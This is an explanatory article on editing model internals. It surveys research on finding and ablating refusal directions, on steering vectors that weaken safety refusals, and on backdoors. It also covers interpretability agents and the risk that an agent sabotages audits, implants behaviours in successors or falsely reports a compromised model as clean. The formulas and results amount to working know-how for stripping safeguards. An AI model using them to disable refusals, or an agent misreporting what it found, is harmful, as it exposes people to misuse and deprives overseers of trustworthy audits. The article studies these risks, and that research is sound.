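# Is skill at editing the internals of AI models dangerous? Removing safeguards, implanting behaviours and the case of interpretability agents

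## Model internals, safeguards and the idea of a restricted research agent

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers design the training procedure, which determines how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out what a model has learned by examining the computation inside it. Researchers can now sometimes find the part of a model that contributes to a behaviour and change the behaviour by altering that part. The same skill can be used to correct a fault, such as a habit of flattering the user, or to remove a safeguard, such as declining to help someone build a weapon.

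### Weights, activations and directions

*Weights* are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model computes. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. Large models can have hundreds of billions of them, according to Scientific American. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, and they change with every word.

Most current chatbots are transformers, a design that cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives each token a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module carries information between positions in the text, and a second module, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither module replaces the list. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that the list after layer L is a plain sum:

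h_L = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the list the token started with. The running list that each layer reads from and adds to is called the *residual stream*. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove one and see how the output changes, a test called *ablation*.

If the list holds several thousand numbers, the model's state at one position is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A *direction* is a vector in that space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. Researchers look for directions rather than single meaningful numbers mainly because individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. The working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that activations are roughly a sum of such vectors, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each coefficient a measures how strongly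 one concept is present. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts people can often name. Each of the many directions it finds is called a *sparse autoencoder feature*.

The hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. They also warn against inferring too much from a direction that works. Researchers have found a *refusal direction*, whose presence makes a model more likely to decline a request, but its effect does not prove that refusal resides only there. This gap is serious for a scientist but may not matter much to someone who only wants to remove the behaviour, since an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it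 is incomplete. Conversely, a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control, because other parts of the network can compensate.

### Reading, steering and editing

Reading a model's activations does not change the model. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether, for example, a sentence is about a man or a woman. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

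To find that out, the researcher has to intervene in the model. *Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice as soon as the patient objects. The researcher collects pairs of statements, one holding to an assessment under pressure and one giving in, takes the average difference between their activations, and adds a multiple of it at each step while the chatbot writes. This makes the chatbot less likely to give in. The old behaviour returns when the addition stops, and the effect often weakens on tasks unlike those in the original pairs. A researcher can also remove the part of the activations that lies along a direction. *Refusal-direction ablation*, which practitioners call "abliteration", removes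 the part along the refusal direction so that the model stops refusing.

Changes to a model's weights persist. The usual way to make them is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples and doesn't require knowing which weights do what. *Weight editing* changes selected weights directly. Barez and colleagues consider a web service whose model outputs the administrator's password whenever a secret marker precedes the question. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its author has chosen. In their example, an engineer traces the password to one layer and slightly changes that layer's weights, so the model stops revealing it. The same method can insert a false association as easily as it can delete one, and they expect more precise editing to make harmful edits harder to detect.

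All of this except fine-tuning through a service requires *white-box access*, meaning access to a model's weights and activations, not only its replies. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, so anyone with the hardware to run it can also read, steer and edit it, and the developer cannot recall modified copies. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers see only text. The developer's staff can perform all three operations on it, as can any outside researchers they admit, any thief who copies the weights, and any AI system the staff assign to the job.

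### What a refusal covers

Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then turns a model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Refusal restricts the use of abilities the model already has, so removing it exposes those abilities without creating new ones.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows that an AI agent's refusals can depend on very few training examples. Researchers trained agents to operate a computer, and one trained on the full mix of examples avoided 66.3% of attacks on a safety test. An agent trained without 81 examples of explicit refusal avoided only 13%, but did slightly better at ordinary computer tasks, completing 53.2% compared with 49.7%. The researchers trained these agents separately and did not edit a finished model, so the result tells us more about where refusal comes from than about how easily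 it can be removed.

A trained model can also lose its refusal behaviour while still recognising harm. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) concerns models that pass a text through the same block of layers several times before answering. With a single pass, a model called Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its measured ability to detect harm but only 16% of its measured refusal. Its ability at ordinary tasks fell by an intermediate amount. Refusal declined faster than harm detection in all three models tested, but faster than task ability in only one, so the evidence that refusal separates from general ability is weaker.

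The refusal direction seems to come from the training that teaches a model to refuse. In a case study of one small model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the direction can be explained by how activations change when the model learns the first token of a refusal.

If this is right, the danger of a model stripped of its safeguards depends on how capable the model is. A small model without refusals may answer every question about pathogens but get most of them wrong. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on this idea. It provides ways to remove a model's safeguards and measure how the result differs from the safety-trained original. Its case study examines dangerous biology knowledge in Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

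Besides relying on the model to refuse, developers can put filters around it to block dangerous requests or replies. Editing the model does not remove these filters, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Developers can also try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, and where they succeed, an attacker has nothing to expose. Barez and colleagues caution that conventional methods often suppress such knowledge without eliminating it, so it can come back.

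### An AI that studies other AIs

Examining a model by hand is slow, and a sparse autoencoder can yield millions of features. This is why researchers are interested in the *interpretability agent*, an AI system that designs and runs experiments on the internals of another model. In a harmless case, the agent might read passages that strongly activate an unnamed feature and label it as responding to Python code for reading and writing files. A second AI system then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. If the predictions match the real activations, the label stands.

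Barez and colleagues also describe a more active kind of agent. To test a model for a concealed gender bias, the agent checks whether the activations carry information about gender, builds a steering vector from what it finds, and tests whether the model uses that direction. It chooses the layers itself and works without human help. This audit is useful, but it requires the agent to know how to steer a model. Some agents also edit weights. In *weight-space programming*, an AI agent inspects and edits another model's weights to meet a goal stated in plain language.

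In *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety doesn't grow much, Holden Karnofsky wrote that interpretability research looks particularly promising for automation. AI systems could run a great many analyses fairly quickly and reach a conclusion about how a bigger, more sophisticated system thinks. Much of the appeal is that the system doing the analysis could be weaker than the one it examines, and so perhaps easier to trust.

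The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described when such help would be most valuable. In what he calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", the most advanced AIs are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to build AI safely, judge its risks and restrain it when necessary, but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions around them. Carlsmith argues that if the world can slow AI development only for a limited time, it is best to spend that time in this zone, because pausing earlier would mean less help from AI and pausing later would mean working with systems that could already take over. He thinks it is unclear whether the zone exists. AIs capable enough to do the work might already be able to seize power, and even if the zone exists, AI development could move through it too quickly for anyone to benefit.

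That definition covers a level of capability and the precautions around it, so a system in the sweet spot need not be narrow and could be good at many things. The idea of restriction is closer to one possibility Karnofsky discusses in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a system that can help with alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) but does not understand human psychology and cannot manipulate people. In the same post, he counts the ability to rewrite a "digital brain" among his hopes. He still sees a risk that limited systems of this sort might be just as useful for making AI more powerful.

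Others have tried to make this hope a priority for developers. *LLMs for Alignment Research* argues for making language models comparatively more useful for safety work than for capabilities work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a proposal by Greenblatt and Stastny to make AI able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. The essay calls this a bad idea but credits the two with being open about the trade-off that some general acceleration might be unavoidable.

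A *domain-restricted* AI system is one meant to be useful in one field and unable to do serious harm outside it. People disagree about whether an interpretability agent can be domain-restricted. One difficulty, which Carlsmith grants in a later essay, is that alignment research touches a wider and more dangerous range of subjects than narrower sciences do, including computer security and human psychology. Keeping an AI ignorant of those subjects would mean departing from the usual practice of training on internet text. Carlsmith still judges the added risk of using AI for alignment research worth taking.

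### Two routes to harm

Skill at editing the internals of AI models could lead to harm in two ways. A person could misuse it, either by downloading a model, removing its refusals and using it for a crime, or by hiding a backdoor in a copy that other people will trust. If an agent does the technical work in these cases, it is only following instructions. An agent with bad aims could also use the skill on the models it studies, even if no human intends harm. It might weaken a safeguard, implant a behaviour in a successor, or report that a compromised model is clean.

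*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes between dangerous and misaligned models. A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance by obediently helping a malicious user, and a misaligned model is not necessarily dangerous. The two risks combine when an autonomous model carries out significant parts of a harmful task for ends its operators did not intend.

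The danger of human misuse depends on how much a person gains over cruder methods, and with closed models most outsiders lack the white-box access they would need. An interpretability agent has that access because its job requires it, so its danger depends on whether it has bad aims and whether anyone would notice if it acted on them. Carlsmith regards deliberate sabotage by the AIs doing the work as a very serious way for automated alignment research to fail. But he finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do such research at the level of top human experts will not be scheming against their operators.

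Several kinds of evidence bear on how dangerous the skill itself is and whether an agent that has it can still count as domain-restricted. Controlled experiments can establish that a change to a model's internals causes harmful behaviour. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. A high rate proves little about the skill if ordinary fine-tuning or a cleverly worded prompt works as well, so comparisons with these cruder methods are important. Tests of AI agents show how much of the work still needs a human expert. Defensive experiments are also relevant, since a developer who knows where a safeguard sits may be able to strengthen it. Observation of released models can show whether people use these techniques outside the laboratory. Claims about agents more capable than any yet tested rest on argument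 alone.

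## Experiments that remove refusal

Most research on removing refusal goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They found a single direction in the activations of each of 13 chat models that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing this direction stopped the models from declining harmful requests, while adding it made them decline harmless ones.

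### From two averages to a direction

The researchers started with two sets of instructions, one harmful and one harmless. They ran a model on both and recorded its activations after it had read each instruction but before it began to answer. Then they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (mean of h over harmful instructions) − (mean of h over harmless instructions)

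r = d / |d|

Here h is an activation. The vector d is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Dividing d by its length |d| gives r, a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. The averages differ from place to place inside the model, so this procedure yields many candidates for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions and then tested it on new ones.

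To ablate the direction, they replaced each activation h with

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. The formula subtracts that much and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the average activation is (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). An activation h = (4, 3) has a component along r of 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 times r, which is (2.88, 3.84), leaves h' = (1.12, −0.84). This has no component along r, since 1.12 × 0.6 − 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.

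The same operation turns both averages into (0.32, −0.24). The toy model can no longer tell the two kinds of request apart by their averages, which helps explain why refusal might fail. But the harmless average has moved too, because it had a component along r to begin with. The formula doesn't guarantee that the model will still handle ordinary requests properly, so researchers have to measure the side effects. Conversely, adding the full difference (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 2) gives (5, 6), the harmful average. In a real model the match is only approximate, because a change at one point alters what later layers compute.

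An editor can subtract the direction r each time the model runs, or get the same effect by permanently changing the weights. The permanent edit changes the weights of every component that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along r. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so their results for one hold for the other. They judged that the technique added little to the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

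### Results in thirteen models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (weights). Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. After the ablation, the models refused fewer of them and gave more unsafe replies. Llama 3 8B, for example, had declined to write an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction, but after the ablation it wrote the article in the style of a tabloid exposé.

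The researchers scored every reply both by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a separate model judge whether the content was unsafe. The phrase search alone would be misleading, since a reply without an apology can still be incoherent or beside the point.

They also added the direction while giving the models 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

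Removing the direction makes refusals disappear, but that alone could mean the researchers had damaged the model, since a broken model doesn't refuse either. Adding the direction produces refusals, which damage would hardly do. Together the results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. An experiment on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, also supports this. Attackers sometimes append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request to get past the refusal. With one such string, the strength of the refusal direction in the model's activations fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Nobody had edited this model, so the direction seems to be part of how it normally refuses. However, the test covered only one string, and Arditi and colleagues do not claim to have explained such attacks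 in general.

They also left open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector, but the vector might equally represent a concept such as harm or danger.

How often the edited models complied with harmful requests depended on the model and its system prompt, a standing text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. On a second test of 159 harmful requests, the three largest Qwen models reached attack success rates between 78% and 84%. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with that prompt the edited 7-billion-parameter version had a success rate of 22.6% and the 70-billion version 4.4%. Without it, the rates rose to 79.9% and 62.9%. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between the families. A system prompt offers little protection for an open-weight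 model, because anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out.

The edit had little effect on most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. On such tests, all the edited models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores. Accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models tend to refuse. The drop may therefore reflect changed behaviour on sensitive topics more than lost knowledge.

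These scores matter because an edit that crippled the model would be much less worrying. But they measure ability on ordinary tasks, and the refusal tests measure only whether a model complies with a harmful request. Neither shows that the harmful answers are correct or usable. A judge model that labels instructions unsafe does not check whether they work, so a confident, wrong answer can count as a successful attack.

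Later evidence suggests that the gap can be large. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the paper's own main tests, which cover eight of the ten models discussed at the end of this section, a classifier rated only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

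### One direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper refers to "a single direction", a phrase that much of the later research disputes. It can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that the model has only one direction for refusal. The paper's experiments supported only the first claim.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions. They used optimisation rather than a difference of averages, adjusting a vector until adding it induced refusal and removing it suppressed refusal but left the replies to harmless requests much as before. The resulting vectors had milder side effects. Across seven models, the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was on average 40% smaller than with the difference of averages.

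They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. Take N vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and form every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

The result is a cone, which for two vectors is the quarter of a plane between them. Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal, not only the vectors at its edges. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimensions increased. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support cones with more dimensions, possibly because their residual streams have more room for separate directions.

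A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they could all act on a single mechanism. When two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the component along the other untouched at the point of the edit. But the network then applies non-linear operations that can mix the two, and when the researchers ablated one direction, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test of whether directions are independent, called *representational independence*. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the presence of the other unchanged at every layer.

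Several refusal directions approximately passed the test. Each suppressed refusal better than a random vector did, though the success rate fell with each additional direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together worked better than removing them one at a time, and removing four or more together also worked better than removing the difference of averages. This is fairly strong evidence for more than one mechanism. However, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept the directions from being fully distinct.

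In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal occupies a continuous region of activation space, which several closely related directions describe better than one average direction or a set of perpendicular ones. They fitted a grid of representative points to the activations that harmful instructions produce, then subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from each point. This is the same as the original method if the grid has only one point. They used larger grids and removed between two and seven of the resulting directions at once.

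Removing several directions worked better than removing one on all eight models the researchers tested. The attack success rate rose from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 88% to 94% on Qwen2.5 3B. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions also reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts from 8.82 to 2.18, and made the activations on harmful prompts much less varied.

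The comparison was not quite even, however, because Piras and colleagues chose their combinations through a long search that rewarded successful attacks, then reported the number of directions that did best for each model. The single direction was selected with much less searching, so some of the gain may come from the extra search. The number of directions probably matters too on Llama 2 7B, where success rose from 46% with four directions to 59% with seven after equally long searches. For the same model, they measured 0% success with a single direction and could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported, which suggests that these figures are sensitive to details of the set-up.

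Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. They may lack the information to answer or the ability to do what the user wants, or they may decline a harmless request by mistake. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the model for which they report the comparison in detail, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals over missing information or ability.

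But adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more harmful requests and, at almost the same rate, more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. A direction taken from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it was not, while one taken from incomplete requests led it to express confusion briefly. At the highest strengths the models refused nearly everything, so the similarity there is weak evidence that the directions work alike. But Joad and colleagues report the same overall trade-off at lower strengths, though refusals rose somewhat more gradually with several of the directions unrelated to safety.

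The directions differed more when they were removed. On a pool that mixed the kinds of refusal, ablating the main safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in the Qwen model, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. A possible explanation comes from sparse autoencoder features. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and a larger number were active only for particular topics or styles. On this account, the eleven directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, and adding any of them strengthens the common core.

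In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute by measurement. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions needed to control it reliably, both by adding and by removing. Using more directions should improve control up to that number, but hardly at all beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

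Removing a single direction was enough to stop refusals that come from safety training. Several methods of computing the direction worked about equally well, which fits the finding that more than one suitable direction exists. But when the researchers instructed a model to decline every request, including harmless ones, removing even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals. The removal had little effect in Llama 3.1 and made Qwen2.5's replies less coherent. Removing the directions that controlled safety refusals did little to stop these instructed refusals, so a model that has lost its trained refusals may still decline when someone tells it to.

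Wang and colleagues found that one direction is enough to remove refusal, while Piras and colleagues made large gains by using several. These findings may differ partly because the groups measured success differently. Wang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that was not a refusal, whereas Piras and colleagues required a classifier to judge that the reply was harmful and did what the request demanded. A polite, vague answer would therefore count as a success only under Wang and colleagues' measure. On Qwen2.5 3B, the only model both groups studied, their results hardly differ, since the extra directions added only about six percentage points. The groups also tested different versions of Llama, so the larger gain on Llama 3 8B does not directly contradict the result for Llama 3.1.

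One direction, then, often seems to provide most of the control over safety refusals in models of this size, even though refusal has a more complex structure. That structure matters most when a single direction works poorly, as on some of the Llama models, or when a developer has protected one direction and assumes there are no others.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They did not compare refusals with answers, so the direction could combine the model's recognition that a request is harmful with its tendency to refuse. Several studies have tried to separate the two.

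Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. In a forum post about the work, the researchers add that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally judges to be harmless.

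The difference depends partly on where in the text one reads the activations. *HARC* (2026) describes the harmfulness direction as the one that appears at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction as the one that appears after it, just before the reply begins. Subtracting the averages in the same way gives noticeably different vectors at the two positions.

In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.16, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). The harmfulness direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests very clearly, so the weak overlap doesn't mean that the model failed to detect the harm.

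*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also reports a difference in timing in six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Harmfulness could still be read from the activations during the reasoning, while the MLP modules pushed strongly towards refusal mainly as the answer began.

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a model whose refusal direction has been ablated may still represent a dangerous request as harmful and answer it anyway, much as the recurrent models described earlier did with fewer passes. In that case, the 2024 experiments identified something that controls whether a model refuses, which is not necessarily what the model uses to detect harmful requests.

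*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which studied a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, found that searching for phrases such as "I am sorry" is a less reliable way to detect refusals in such models. Most of the experiments above used models that answer directly, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying.

### Do newer models resist removal?

The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, and newer safety training might have spread refusal over more directions or more parts of the network. The developer of a newer removal method says that older, direction-based methods increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this by comparing an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models.

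Young edited each model with three or four direction-based methods and with the developer's method, which instead optimises changes to the weights so that the model's internal outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones, while the outputs on harmless requests stay the same. Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing, and an automatic judge counted the refusals. If the newer model of a pair still refused more often than the older one, removal had become harder by this measure.

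The table gives the change from the older to the newer release in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more. The figures for direction-based methods are averages over the methods Young used on each pair.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based methods | After the optimised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
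| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The changes ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 for the optimised method. With direction-based methods, newer models would have seemed to resist removal strongly if only the OLMo models had been tested, and not at all if only the Mistral models had been.

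Three of the newer models refused considerably more than their predecessors even before editing, which complicates the comparison. In the larger Qwen pair, the gap after direction-based editing was about as large as the gap before it, so the newer model may simply have started with more refusals. That doesn't explain the OLMo result, because the two original models refused almost equally often and a large gap appeared only after direction-based editing.

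The choice of method mattered just as much. The simplest direction-based method failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. The optimised method cut the same model's refusals to 0.6%. An auditor who tried only the first method would have concluded that the model was robust. In the larger Qwen pair, it was the optimised method that seemed less effective on the newer model, which still refused 40.4% of the prompts, compared with 6.1% for the older one.

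Young's design cannot establish that refusal in the newer Gemma and OLMo models no longer lies along a few directions, because the methods differ in many respects besides their assumptions about directions. The models also differ in other ways. For instance, the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each module's output before it enters the residual stream, which lets part of an ablated direction through. Correcting for this rescaling reduced refusals in all four models, but it did not close the gap between the OLMo releases, and it lowered the newer Gemma's average ability by more than 21 points.

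The choice of prompts could even reverse which model refused more often after editing. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code, and the other 772 came from public test sets. After direction-based editing, the newer Gemma model refused the code requests 49.3 percentage points more often than the older one, but refused the public prompts 6.8 points less often.

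Chance also affected the results, because the search for the best edit involves random choices. When Young repeated the search for the pair of small Qwen models, the share of refusals changed by a median of 9.4 points between runs, and by 25.2 in one case. The 14.2-point increase after the optimised method disappeared in the second run. Young ran the search only once for each of the larger models. Young accounted for this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo pair's increase after direction-based editing stood out under both. No human checked the judge's labels, and the models answered with their reasoning switched off, which could matter if part of the refusal happens during reasoning.

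The results also depended on how long Young searched for an edit and how far an edited model could drift from the original on harmless requests. In three of the four larger pairs, changing the permitted drift reversed which type of method had lost more effectiveness on the newer model, as measured on the prompts used for the search. "Harder" in this study means that more refusals remained after a fixed and fairly modest effort. For a model of 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median effort was 18 minutes of computing for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for the optimised one.

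Within these limits, most edits reduced the models' ability only slightly. Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, average ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Edited copies that other people had published refused even less often. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, against 14.0% for Young's best edit of that model. One copy of Olmo-3.1-32B, the newer OLMo model, which had looked the most resistant to direction-based editing, refused 0.7%, against 10.8% for Young's best edit. The average ability of both copies stayed within one point of the originals.

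## Experiments that steer a running model toward harm

Most of the experiments above removed a direction from a model's activations, whereas steering adds one. In some experiments, researchers steer a model toward harmful behaviour on purpose, while in others they steer it for a harmless reason and find that it answers dangerous requests more often.

### Direction and strength

Steering replaces an activation h with

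h' = h + αv

Here v is the direction, and the number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the activation toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away.

Steering adds a fixed amount, whereas ablation subtracts an amount that depends on the activation. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the activations (4, 3) and (2, 2) had components of 4.8 and 2.8 along it. Ablation reduces both components to 0. Steering with α = −4.8 reduces the first to 0 but overshoots on the second, taking it to −2. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so inspecting the model's files would not reveal it, whereas a weight edit is saved in the file and copied with it.

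The same α can have very different effects because activations vary considerably in size between layers and between model families, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out. If v has length 1, then α = 5 adds a vector 5% as long as an activation of length 100, but 50% as long as one of length 10. Many researchers therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's typical length.

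Raising α strengthens the trait only up to a point. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the text fell steadily toward zero. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation. A model's activations normally stay near a limited region of the space, and the later layers decode them reliably only there. A large addition moves them out of that region. The formula also suggests that once αv is much longer than h, the activations for different words become nearly alike, and the later layers lose information about what the user asked. A heavily steered model may therefore give no harmful answers only because its output is unreadable.

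### Harm nobody intended

Developers might steer a model to change its tone or personality without considering safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested how this affects refusal in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them harmful requests, both on their own and combined with two simple attacks. One attack tells the model not to apologise or refuse, and the other specifies how its reply must begin.

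Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Compliance with plain requests usually changed by less than 15 points, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5 14B, which complied with 4% of harmful requests when unsteered and 42% when steered toward "self-awareness". Combining steering with a simple attack raised this to 80%.

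The name of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might guess, but steering toward coordination with other AIs lowered it. The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Vectors pointing partly against the refusal direction weakened refusal, and those pointing partly along it strengthened refusal. This pattern was clearest under the attack that dictates the opening, where the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models but absent in the smallest.

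To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues used the ablation formula to remove the refusal direction from each steering vector instead of from the model's activations. If the overlap explained the whole effect, the edited vectors would not affect refusal. In the five larger models, however, the effect on attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap causes some of the damage but not most of it. Refusal may involve further directions, as the cones described by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest, or later layers may rebuild the removed component.

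*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up, supports the idea that the measured refusal direction is the wrong thing to remove. For each steering vector, the researchers used optimisation to find a component they could remove to restore refusal while preserving the trait. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised average attack success from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the refusal direction from the vectors reduced this only to 10.8%, while removing the optimised component reduced it to 2.3%. Most of the damage could therefore be removed without losing the trait the researchers wanted, though a developer would have to look for the damage.

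The traits in these experiments concern a model's character, which may have some natural connection to refusal. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors with two more ordinary aims in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One vector made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, went from refusing 18% of them to 1%. The other vector made the models reply in JSON, a format for structured data.

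Both vectors also weakened refusal of harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on 400 plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, since the researchers made it by reversing the sign of a refusal vector. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because nothing in the vector's construction concerned safety.

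Steering also helped attackers who could only send text and read the replies. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama 2 7B, 88.75% against the copy steered toward JSON and 95% against the copy steered toward compliance.

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss at two levels. The first concerns the opening words of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply y to a request x splits into two factors:

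P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

On this account, safety training acts mostly on the first factor, by making the model likely to open with an apology. A vector that favours "Sure" or the opening bracket of a JSON reply makes the apology less likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began. Measurements are consistent with this account, since the steered and original models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and soon became more similar.

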